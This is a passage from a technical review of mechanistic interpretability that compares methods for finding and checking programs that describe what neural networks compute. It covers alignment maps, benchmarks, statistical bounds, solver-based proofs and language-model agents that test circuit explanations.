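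A second reply is to test the map on new inputs. Geiger and colleagues argue that generalization and prediction are the most useful way to approach these questions. The theorem proves that a suitable map exists, but it doesn't show that anyone can learn the map from a limited number of examples. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, the learned map failed on the new names. But the test inputs have to be different enough from the training inputs, because in the main experiments the maps worked on new test examples even for models with random weights.

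### Linear maps can mislead too

Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, show that restricting the maps to linear ones is not enough. They trained a linear map to find a rule that no competent English speaker follows, in which masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones. The map succeeded in Pythia-1B, which handles ordinary subject-verb agreement. Swaps that were supposed to change the subject's gender changed the verb from singular to plural.

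As a simplified example, suppose one coordinate, g, is −1 for "the man" and 1 for "the woman", and the model writes "are" if another coordinate, n, is positive and "is" otherwise. Both subjects are singular, so n is −1 for both. A linear map can describe the state with the variables g and n − g, which are −1 and 0 for "the man". Copying g = 1 from "the woman" while holding n − g at 0 changes n to 1, and the model writes "are". As in the parity example, the choice of variables creates this effect of g on the verb, which is absent from the model's ordinary computation.

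A parasite feature, as Sutter and colleagues call it, combines a direction that distinguishes the inputs with another that controls the output, even though the model doesn't use the first to set the second. They prove that a linear map can find such a feature whenever both directions exist and the inputs are separated clearly enough along them.

Unlike the gender rule, the second example is a plausible mechanism. Adding 27 and 64 requires carrying a 1 from the ones column to the tens column, and researchers had suggested that Llama-3.1-8B might have an internal variable for this. Searching with rotations did not find one, but a slightly more flexible linear map found a variable that produced the right changes, such as turning 91 into 81 when the carry was removed.

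Sutter and colleagues then deleted the two dimensions in which the map had found the variable. The model's accuracy on addition fell only from 99.1 to 98.8 percent. This is strong evidence that the model hardly needed those dimensions, but not proof, because other parts of the model could have compensated for the loss. The geometry also suggested a parasite feature, because the direction that separated the inputs was at right angles to the one that changed the answer. For ordinary number agreement, which the model does compute, the two directions could be aligned.

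A language model would readily propose a carry variable. If it had written the carrying algorithm in Python, the program would have given the right sums and passed this interchange test, even though the network being studied may not add that way.

### Comparing networks without an alignment map

In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026), Sun and Toneva look for differences between algorithms without matching individual variables. They use the task of checking whether ten numbers are a rearrangement of 1 to 10. One method sorts the list and compares it with 1, 2, 3 and so on. Another looks for duplicates, since ten numbers from 1 to 10 with no duplicates must include each number once.

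Sun and Toneva wrote six algorithms in RASP, four based on sorting and two on counting, and built 100 transformers for each. All 600 were at least 96 percent accurate, so accuracy is weak evidence of which algorithm a transformer uses. Their method compares two networks by creating variants of each, changing only parts that don't matter to its behaviour. If the networks share an algorithm, the first network's internal vectors should be at least as similar to the second network's as to those of its own variants. The score is near 1 for networks that this comparison cannot distinguish and near 0 for networks that clearly differ.

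Networks with the same algorithm had high scores. The average was 0.43 within the sorting group and 0.01 between sorting and counting. The method also worked on ordinary language models. Earlier studies had found that GPT-2 and Pythia models use different circuits for indirect object identification. The average score was 0.13 between the two families, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within them.

These scores show whether two networks work alike, but not how either one works. Researchers could compile a candidate program into a transformer and compare that transformer with a trained network. A low score would be hard to interpret, though, because the compiled network might store the same variables in a very different form.

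### Programs for a simulated fish brain

Neuroscientists face a similar problem when they model recordings of brain activity, except that they don't know the true circuit. *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (Lueckmann, Jain and Januszewski, 2026) avoids this difficulty by using a simulated zebrafish larva. The fish sees moving stripes, and a circuit modelled on real zebrafish controls how it swims. Because researchers wrote the circuit, they can compare any proposed mechanism with the correct one.

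Google's Gemini 3 Flash wrote Python programs to predict the activity of 36 units in this circuit over 256 milliseconds. A tree search chose which programs to revise further based on how well they predicted data from three patterns of movement. The best program predicted new data from these patterns significantly better than standard forecasting methods did, but it failed on a fourth pattern that the search had not used. Its units also influenced one another differently from those in the true circuit.

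Lueckmann and colleagues then ran a second search constrained by a wiring diagram, which showed the connections but not their strengths or whether they excite or inhibit. This search found a program that also worked on the fourth pattern, and the signs and strengths of its connections closely matched the true ones.

This experiment tests internal mechanisms, although in a simulated brain circuit rather than a trained network. Predicting the activity of all 36 units is a much stricter requirement than predicting the fish's behaviour, but it still did not lead to the right mechanism.

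In another test, a wrong model scored better than the right one. Lueckmann and colleagues ran the true circuit without its visual input, and it predicted activity worse than a simple average of past activity did. Without input, activity in the true circuit dies away, while the average happens to reflect the constant stimulation the fish was receiving. Something similar could happen in a language model if a program for one component did not have the information that the component receives from earlier layers.

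Researchers know every connection in an artificial network and how strong each one is. But most layers connect nearly everything to everything else, so knowing the connections rules out few programs until someone removes the ones that don't matter, as Huang and colleagues did for D-RASP.

### Fitting every example and failing the next

Two benchmarks measure how often programs that fit the available data fail in new situations. Both use programs, not trained networks, as the hidden systems, and both score an answer only by its predictions.

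*ReplaySCM* (Batzoglou, 2026) gives a solver sets of observations of several binary variables. A hidden formula determines each variable from others, and some observations come from interventions that hold a variable at a fixed value. The solver has to write a formula for every variable except the inputs. If A and B are never both 1 in the observations, "A or B" and "A xor B" fit equally well, and an intervention that sets both to 1 would distinguish them.

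The easier version of the benchmark shows solvers a causal order, in which each variable depends only on earlier ones, while the harder version hides it. The table shows how often solvers' programs reproduced all the observations, and how many of those programs also predicted every new intervention correctly.

| Solver | Order shown: fits all observations | Of these, correct on all new interventions | Order hidden: fits all observations | Of these, correct on all new interventions |
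|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 61.2% | 56.2% | 62.8% | 46.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 64.0% | 45.6% | 41.6% | 39.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 39.2% | 66.3% | 18.4% | 65.2% |
| Symbolic search | 98.0% | 60.8% | 90.0% | 59.6% |

The language models had one attempt and no tools, and newer models may find fitting programs more often. That alone would not be enough, because the main difficulty was that several programs could fit the same observations. The symbolic search found a fitting program for nearly every task, but about 40 percent of those programs mispredicted the result of at least one new intervention.

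Batzoglou also added observations until no alternative program found by language models or search methods still fitted the data. Language models still did worse when the order was hidden, so ambiguous data cannot explain all their errors. On the original tasks with hidden order, GPT-5.4 identified most of the dependencies between variables but got all of them right in only 28 percent of tasks.

*UNSATZ* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) also hides some of the variables. In one of its 80 simulated systems, two populations compete only because each uses up a resource that the other needs. A language model can measure the populations but is not told that the resources exist. It spends a limited budget on experiments and proposes equations, and the benchmark fits the numerical coefficients. The final program has to predict the system's behavior under conditions outside the usual range, under new interventions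 and over much longer runs.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 48 of the 80 systems and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 solved 38. Seven other models solved between 17 and 24. To find out why attempts failed, Ji and colleagues refitted the coefficients of the true equations to the data each model had collected. In 268 of the 490 failed attempts, the fitted equations passed the hidden tests. In these cases, the models had collected enough data but proposed the wrong structure.

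Fitting a program with the wrong structure to better data rarely fixed it. For systems that GPT-6 Astra had solved, Ji and colleagues fitted the other models' failed programs to Astra's data, and only 11 of 197 passed. The models also tended to choose revisions that fitted the existing data more closely over those that predicted better. In one ecological system, the last program from a DeepSeek model had 76 percent less error on the collected data than its first, but its predictions diverged on a hidden test with larger starting populations.

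Of the 230 programs that passed, 224 contained different terms from the true equations. Some of these differences may be harmless, because the same relationship can be written in several ways. But 25 programs had the wrong number of hidden variables and still predicted the new interventions accurately enough to pass. Counting them as correct is reasonable for forecasting, but they would mislead a researcher who wanted to know how many hidden variables the system has.

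### When a few examples are enough

The best evidence for trusting a program that fits comes from Singhal, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs*. ERM (empirical risk minimization) means choosing the candidate with the fewest errors on the available examples. If some program with L symbols computes the correct rule, a search through all programs from shortest to longest finds a program whose error rate on new examples is at most

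(L · log|Σ| + log(2L²/δ)) / m

with probability 1 − δ. Here |Σ| is the number of symbols in the language, m is the number of examples, and the logarithms are natural. The new examples must come from the same source as the old ones.

Under the formula, a larger vocabulary weakens the evidence. For a 20-symbol program, 200 examples and δ = 0.05, the error rate is guaranteed to be at most 28 percent if the language has ten symbols. With 128 symbols, the limit is 53 percent, no better than guessing between two answers. With 2,000 examples, the limits fall to 2.8 and 5.3 percent. A larger vocabulary may also make the right program shorter, which would offset some of the increase in the limit.

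These are worst-case limits, and actual results can be much better. Singhal and colleagues asked a language model to propose programs from labelled examples, tested each program on examples the model had not seen, and kept the one with the fewest errors. The tasks included computing parity, recognizing palindromes and testing whether numbers are prime. With 200 examples, the method often recovered the exact rule, and many of the programs worked on inputs far longer than those in the examples. Parity suits this method especially well because two different parity rules disagree on half of all inputs, so a wrong parity rule has only a one in 2²⁰⁰ chance of matching 200 random examples.

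Some searches fail, and a wrong program can still match most of the labels. In one search for a rule that identifies prime numbers, the language model first proposed simple rules about digits, which failed. It then tried rules based on remainders after division, which were highly accurate on the training examples but wrong. Finally, it proposed the Miller–Rabin test, a standard algorithm for primes, which matched every label. Programmers know this algorithm well, so the language model probably reproduced it from its training data.

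Singhal and colleagues test only inputs and outputs. Dividing a number by every smaller prime would identify the same primes as Miller–Rabin, so no one could tell from any set of labels which method had produced them.

Their experiments also show why the rule behind a task may be a poor guess about a network's mechanism. Transformers trained on the same kinds of examples often fitted them but did not generalize reliably to longer inputs, so they had not learned the rule that the language model recovered. To extract a program from one of these transformers, researchers would have to label the examples with the transformer's own answers, including its mistakes. The correct program might be a collection of partial rules that no programmer would write.

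## What open vocabularies cost in verification, and how to lower the cost

Python can express whatever rule a network follows, even a collection of partial rules that no programmer would write. But the more a language can express, the harder it is to prove anything about its programs. Researchers can run a Python program on thousands of inputs and still not know whether it matches the network on the rest. Smaller languages sometimes allow a proof that it does, and several recent methods try to keep this advantage while restricting the search for programs as little as possible.

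### Five kinds of check

Researchers can compare a program with all or part of a network in five ways. The table lists them roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Check | What researchers do | Does it work for Python programs? |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement on samples | Compare outputs on some inputs | Yes |
| Replacement | Run the network with the program in place of a component | Yes |
| Interchange interventions | Make matching swaps of internal values in the network and the program, and compare the outputs | Only if the program names its intermediate values |
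| Equivalence checking on a bounded domain | Prove that outputs agree on every input in a finite set, or find an exception | If the set is small, or the program uses only operations that a solver can handle |
| Proof for all inputs | Prove that outputs agree on inputs of any length | Sometimes, but no method works for every program |

The order is only rough because the checks differ in how many inputs they cover and in whether they test the network's internals. For example, a single well-chosen swap can distinguish (x + y) + z from x + (y + z), which a proof that two programs give the same outputs on every input can't do.

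Replacement tests a network's internals only to a limited extent. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, compare it and similar interventions with experiments on animals. Briefly silencing a song region in a zebra finch's brain impairs the bird's singing at once, but after permanent damage to the same region, the singing recovers. In language models, later components can also partly compensate for a deleted attention head. If a network still works after a replacement, the program may be right, or the rest of the network may have compensated for the program's errors. Hu and colleagues recommend stating the operation a component is supposed to perform, then predicting which later quantities should change and which should not.

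Interchange interventions do this, but they need a program with named intermediate values. The one-line Python program for the next larger number has none. A researcher could split it in two:

```
larger = [n for n in numbers if n > current]
answer = min(larger)
```

This version implies that the network first represents the list of all larger numbers, whereas the sorting network that Huang and colleagues decompiled seems to score every number and favour those just above the current one. Both Python versions give the right output, but only the second implies anything about intermediate steps, and what it implies is probably false. Every select and aggregate in a RASP program already describes an attention head, but with Python someone has to decide which lines are meant as claims about the network.

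### Why exhaustive checks fail

No procedure can decide, for every pair of Python programs, whether they agree on all inputs. For any program P, we can write a program Q that takes a number n, runs P for n steps, and returns 1 if P has finished and 0 otherwise. P never finishes if and only if Q agrees on all inputs with a program that always returns 0. A procedure that could compare any two programs could therefore tell whether any given program ever finishes, which Alan Turing's 1936 work shows to be impossible.

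People can still prove things about particular programs, such as the three-line D-RASP program for finding the most frequent character. It scores each character by its share of the string, so the most frequent character scores highest whatever the string's length. The proof also shows that the simplified program doesn't determine the answer when no character repeats, because the markers at the two ends then tie with the characters.

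This proof doesn't show whether the network does the same thing as the program. Huang and colleagues' exact translation would guarantee that the two match on all inputs, provided that a constant can replace the division in layer normalization. But once they prune the translation, they know only how often the two agree on test inputs.

Even a small language may have no general procedure for checking whether two programs are equivalent. Whole-number arithmetic with multiplication and a test for zero makes equivalence undecidable, even without loops. To make such a procedure possible, a language's designers have to leave out the right operations. One candidate is C-RASP, a dialect whose limits theorists have studied and which *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs* uses.

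Undecidability matters mainly for claims about inputs of any length. GPT-2 accepts at most 1,024 tokens, so in principle researchers could test every possible input. In practice, this would take too long even for very short inputs. The table assumes inputs of ten tokens and a million checks a second.

| Number of different tokens | Number of inputs | Time to check them all |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.07 billion | 18 minutes |
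| 32 | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 36 years |
| 50,257 (GPT-2) | 10⁴⁷ | 3 × 10³³ years |

Interchange interventions take far longer, because each one requires a pair of inputs. With eight tokens, there are about 10¹⁸ ordered pairs, and swapping just one variable for every pair would take more than 36,000 years.

A solver can sometimes check whether a program matches a network without trying inputs one by one. Researchers write both as formulas, and the solver searches for an input on which they differ. It either returns such an input, called a counterexample, or proves that none exists. For example, it can prove that x + x equals 2x for a million values of x with one step of algebra.

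Solvers work best with additions, comparisons and separate cases, but transformers also use operations that are harder for solvers to handle. Attention multiplies queries by keys, both of which depend on the input. Softmax uses exponentials, and layer normalization divides by a standard deviation. A Python program can add further difficulties, such as unbounded loops or calls to large packages.

### Programs that contain another network

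Hayes and colleagues let their attention programs call tools for analysing grammar. Many such tools are trained networks. If a program sends each verb's attention to the subject that a trained parser identifies, the rule takes one line, but the parser may have millions of weights. Counting the call as one primitive makes the program look much simpler than it is.

The parser also makes errors harder to interpret. If the program and the attention head disagree on a sentence, the rule may be wrong, or the parser may have picked the wrong subject. To prove that the program and the head agree on a whole set of sentences, a solver would have to handle the parser's weights as well as the head's. The program is still informative because it relates the head to a grammatical concept, but it doesn't explain how the head or the parser finds the subject.

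One remedy is to make the grammatical analysis part of the input. Researchers would then claim only that the head attends from verbs to subjects, and test this on sentences in which people have marked the subjects. That claim wouldn't explain how the network recognizes a subject. Or they could replace the parser with an explicit rule, such as "the nearest noun before the verb". That rule is easy to check but wrong for "the keys to the cabinet are", where it picks "cabinet" instead of "keys".

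### Choosing the best of many programs

An open vocabulary makes it easy to generate hundreds of candidates, and the best score among them is partly luck. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, limits how much luck can contribute. Suppose a program gets a score between 0 and 1 on each of n independent sentences. The probability that its average differs from its true mean by more than ε is at most 2e^(−2nε²). With m programs, the probability that at least one average is off by more than ε is at most m times as large, a step known as the union bound. Setting the total to δ and solving for ε gives

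ε = √(ln(2m/δ) / 2n)

With 200 sentences and 95 percent confidence (δ = 0.05), the margin is 0.10 for one program chosen in advance. For the best of 1,664 programs, the number in Hayes and colleagues' collection, the margin is 0.17. A winning program that scores 0.70 could therefore have a true mean as low as 0.53, compared with 0.60 for a program chosen in advance with the same score.

These margins cover the worst case. If scores vary between sentences with a standard deviation of 0.2, the best of 1,664 equally good and unrelated programs will typically score only about 0.05 above its true mean. The margin also grows slowly with the number of candidates, because it depends on that number's logarithm. It reaches only 0.21 with a million candidates. With 1,664 candidates, using about 600 sentences brings it back to 0.10.

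The formula assumes that the candidates were fixed before anyone scored them on these sentences. If a language model revises its program using the sentences on which the program did worst, the revised program depends on those sentences, and the formula no longer applies. The simplest solution is to choose a program with one set of sentences and then measure it on 200 new ones. The margin is then 0.10 again, regardless of how many candidates there were or how the language model produced them.

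Somani (2026) ran into this problem in *Towards Verifiable Transformers* when looking for the part of a GPT-2-sized model that chooses between a square and a curly closing bracket. His first circuit was right on all 256 prompts used to select it. If the circuit had been chosen without using those prompts, this result would imply an error rate of at most 1.2 percent, with 95 percent confidence. On 256 new prompts, the circuit made nine errors, or 3.5 percent. Much of the difference is probably due to choosing the circuit based on the first prompts, although the new prompts may also have been harder.

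Somani then selected a second circuit with 512 prompts, and it made one error on 256 new ones. A third circuit, selected with 768 prompts, made no errors on 512 new ones, but it included all 144 attention heads and so lost most of the simplification.

### Agents that test their own explanations

Language models can also design and run the checks. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, built an agent called HyVE (Hypothesize, Validate, Explain) to test how well they do this. HyVE is given a circuit and has to explain what each component does. It examines the component's activity, proposes a function for it, then writes and runs an experiment to test the proposal. If the experiment refutes the proposal, HyVE tries again, making at most three attempts in total.

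The test set contains 84 circuits with 163 components. The circuits come from small transformers that other researchers compiled from RASP programs and then retrained to make their weights more realistic. The RASP programs provide the correct answers. The variety of tasks makes it less likely that a language model has memorized those answers, a problem that Haklay and colleagues found with well-known circuits.

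Khan and colleagues scored HyVE on assigning each component one of five roles, describing the component's function in words, and describing the task of the whole circuit. Two language models graded the descriptions, and the lower grade counted.

| Measure | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Components with the correct role | 74% | 79% | 76% | 67% |
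| Quality of component descriptions (maximum 100) | 46 | 58 | 59 | 25 |
| Circuits with the correct task description | 63% | 75% | 83% | 25% |
| Code that ran without errors | 52% | 93% | 80% | 62% |

The role scores look better than they are. The five roles are mapper, combiner, indicator, aggregator and router. Judging by the count for each role, all attention heads seem to be aggregators or routers, and all MLP layers seem to have one of the other three roles. If so, someone could get 64 percent of the roles right without looking at the network, by calling every head an aggregator and every MLP layer a mapper. The description scores are more informative, but the best is only 59 out of 100.

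Most failures occurred during validation. Human raters scored the hypotheses and proposed experiments for 17 components. The three proprietary models averaged 1.94 out of 2 on whether each hypothesis followed from HyVE's observations, but scored between 1.24 and 1.71 on whether the proposed experiment would test the hypothesis. GPT-5.4 designed the best experiments, but almost half its attempts to run code failed, often because of ordinary programming mistakes. Claude's code nearly always ran, but its experiments tended to test only part of the hypothesis. Newer models may well make fewer programming mistakes, but that alone would not fix incomplete experiments.

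An agent can give a correct explanation without testing it. Khan and colleagues gave 31 of the circuits to Claude Code, Anthropic's general programming agent, and let it choose its own method. It described as many tasks correctly as HyVE did with the same model, but it intervened on the network in only 15 cases. In 12 others it only observed the network's activity, and in four it worked out the task from the examples without loading the network.

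The distinction between correlation and cause mattered more in an ordinary language model, Llama-3-8B. HyVE had to explain ten components involved in adding three numbers. Some of these components carry information about the answer but barely affect it. Claude explained eight correctly and GPT-5.4 explained six. Gemini, which had written the best descriptions of the artificial circuits, explained only one. It often mistook a correlation with the answer for a cause. This is a single circuit, but it suggests that good results on small artificial networks may not carry over to ordinary language models.

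A more restricted language could remove some of these failures. HyVE states its hypotheses in English and must design a new experiment for each one. If each hypothesis had to name a program variable that the component holds, ordinary software could generate the matching interchange interventions. Khan and colleagues themselves suggest giving agents a more constrained set of tools for running experiments.

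### Free search with a restricted result

Researchers can combine the two approaches by letting a language model propose ideas in any form but accepting only results written in a small language. *Symbolic Regression with a Learned Concept Library* (Grayeli, Sehgal and colleagues, 2024) does this for mathematical formulas. Its system, LaSR, extends PySR, the program that Zhang and colleagues used to find formulas for MLPs.

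In LaSR's main setting, a language model makes about 1 percent of the changes to formulas that PySR would otherwise make at random. After each round, the language model compares the best formulas with the worst and describes in words what the best ones have in common, such as a power law between two variables. These descriptions, called concepts, guide its later changes. The model also derives new concepts from old ones.

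The final formula contains only operators that researchers allowed at the start, so a wrong concept can waste search time but can't introduce an undefined or misleading term. In LILO, by contrast, a language model's names for functions stay in the library, where a wrong name can mislead readers.

Grayeli and colleagues tested LaSR on 100 equations from Richard Feynman's physics lectures, with a little noise in the data. PySR recovered 59. LaSR recovered 72 according to the results table, but 66 according to the paper's introduction. Another experiment started with a small open model and added more language-model help only for the equations still unsolved. LaSR solved 67 equations when the small model made 1 percent of the changes. Raising that share to 10 percent brought the total to 71, and using OpenAI's GPT-3.5 brought it to 72. Language models have certainly seen Feynman's equations in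 training, so a second test used artificially generated equations, and LaSR again did substantially better than PySR.

LaSR's concepts have not yet been shown to help explain trained networks, but *SymTorch* (2026) already applies symbolic regression to parts of such networks, including the arithmetic that language models have learned, and can replace MLP layers with the resulting formulas. LaSR could take over the search for those formulas.

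A restricted result has two disadvantages. If the right formula needs a missing operator, no concept can supply it. And because concepts stay out of the formula, a pattern that occurs five times has to be written out each time.

Library learning can avoid the repetition without making programs harder to check. A function that Stitch learns is an abbreviation for an expression in the base language, so software can replace it with its definition before passing the program to a solver. Readers could see the induction head as one named function, though the solver would still have to process all 11 nodes. Abbreviations also don't help if the base language is already too powerful, as in DreamCoder, whose Lisp-like primitives let a program call itself.

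Researchers could add new primitives on the same principle. Suppose a language model proposes "the next larger number" in Python. A researcher can define it for a solver using only comparisons: y is the next number after x if y is greater than x and no number in the list lies between them. The D-RASP library could then include it, and researchers could still prove things about finite lists. If a proposal has no such definition, researchers can keep it as a hypothesis that they can test on samples but not prove.

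### Proofs for small circuits

*Symbolic Circuit Distillation* (2026) takes a circuit from a network and searches for a short program that provably does the same thing. It is a personal project of Neel Somani, an independent researcher who announced it on Hacker News in January 2026. The evidence for it comes from his announcement and his later paper, and he has published the code.

The circuits come from OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025). OpenAI trained language models in which most weights are zero, so each neuron connects to only a few others. One circuit decides whether a string in Python code should end with a single or a double quotation mark. Two MLP neurons in the first layer detect quotation marks and their type. An attention head then finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the string. OpenAI reports that the circuit still does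 the task when the rest of the model is removed, and that the model fails when the circuit's connections are deleted.

Somani's method trains a tiny network to copy the circuit's outputs on every input in a bounded domain, typically sequences of five to ten tokens from a small alphabet. It then searches for programs built from counters, toggles, threshold detectors and similar parts. A solver compares each candidate with the tiny network, which is easier to express in formulas than the original circuit. The solver either proves that the two agree throughout the domain or returns a counterexample.

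Somani reports one success and one failure in verifying two programs, both of which had matched every example used to find them. The solver proved the bracket-counting program correct throughout its domain. The program for quotation marks did not match the circuit on a sequence of an exclamation mark, a double quotation mark and another exclamation mark. The program correctly predicted a closing double mark, but the circuit chose a single one. The program therefore seems to describe the task better than it describes the circuit.

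For a comparison of outputs, the solver adds little. To confirm that the tiny network matches the circuit everywhere, someone has to run the circuit on the entire domain, and could then compare each candidate program with the same list of outputs. A solver becomes more useful when a claim covers infinitely many cases. For example, Somani asks whether a model's choice between two tokens would survive any small change to the residual stream just before the output. Let m be the difference between the two tokens' scores, and let uₖ be the effect of the stream's coordinate k on that difference. If every coordinate can change by up to ε, the choice is safe exactly when

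m > ε · Σₖ |uₖ|

This covers infinitely many changes with one comparison. It is this simple only because Somani had removed the final layer normalization.

He proved this property and three others for a circuit in a GPT-2-sized model that also chooses between quotation marks. To make a proof feasible, he had to alter the model considerably. He simplified softmax and the MLPs' nonlinear function, removed layer normalization with almost no loss in performance, and replaced two attention heads with short programs. The final circuit needs only one of those programs and has three connections. Checking all four properties on 1,280 prompts took 67 seconds, whereas an earlier method took about eight minutes just to write out the formulas for one prompt.

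The proof applies to the altered circuit on those prompts, and Somani doesn't claim that the original heads follow the program. Even in the altered model, the program is partly redundant. When he deleted both heads before installing any programs, the model still chose the right mark on 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts. When he installed the programs and retrained the whole model, it learned to do the task entirely without them. He then trained only the parts through which the programs write to the residual stream, so that the model couldn't learn a new way to bypass them.

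Each of these methods gives up something different to get a proof. OpenAI's models are much smaller than leading models and have to be trained from scratch, which is inefficient. Symbolic Circuit Distillation doesn't change the circuit, but it handles only short inputs and a few types of program that Somani designed by hand. If none of these fits, another type of program still might. Somani's altered model is closer in size to a real language model, but the more he changes it, the less we learn from the proof about the original model.

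### Comparing circuits with logical rules

In *From Circuit Evidence to Mechanistic Theory*, Aljaafari, Carvalho and Freitas (2026) look for a common language for comparing many circuits, rather than proving what one circuit computes. They describe each circuit in two ways. The first description summarizes what the circuit's components do, based on causal evidence and the kinds of token involved. The second is a set of logical conditions on the circuit's structure, learned by inductive logic programming, a method that finds general rules from examples.

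The conditions don't depend on the size of the model. A rule might require that an MLP layer feeds a later attention head. Somani's three-connection circuit satisfies this rule because its first MLP layer feeds the program head in layer 7. Substituting these two components for "an MLP layer" and "a later attention head" makes the rule part of the circuit's description. Logicians call this relation θ-subsumption, where θ is the substitution. A computer can always determine whether it holds, although the search can be slow. Whether one rule logically implies another is undecidable in general, so researchers who use θ-subsumption accept missing some implications to get a test that always finishes.

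Aljaafari and colleagues report that their rules separate types of circuit substantially better than standard ways of comparing graphs, and that the rules transfer between models of different sizes and families. The descriptions also distinguish tasks that a model solves by copying with attention from tasks that it solves by linking pieces of information in its MLP layers.

Such rules could help identify mechanisms that recur across networks, even when the networks' raw matrices are too different for Stitch to match. But the rules specify how components are connected without giving the values that pass between them. A circuit that copies the type of a quotation mark and one that outputs the opposite type could satisfy the same structural rule, and only a program or a causal test would distinguish them.
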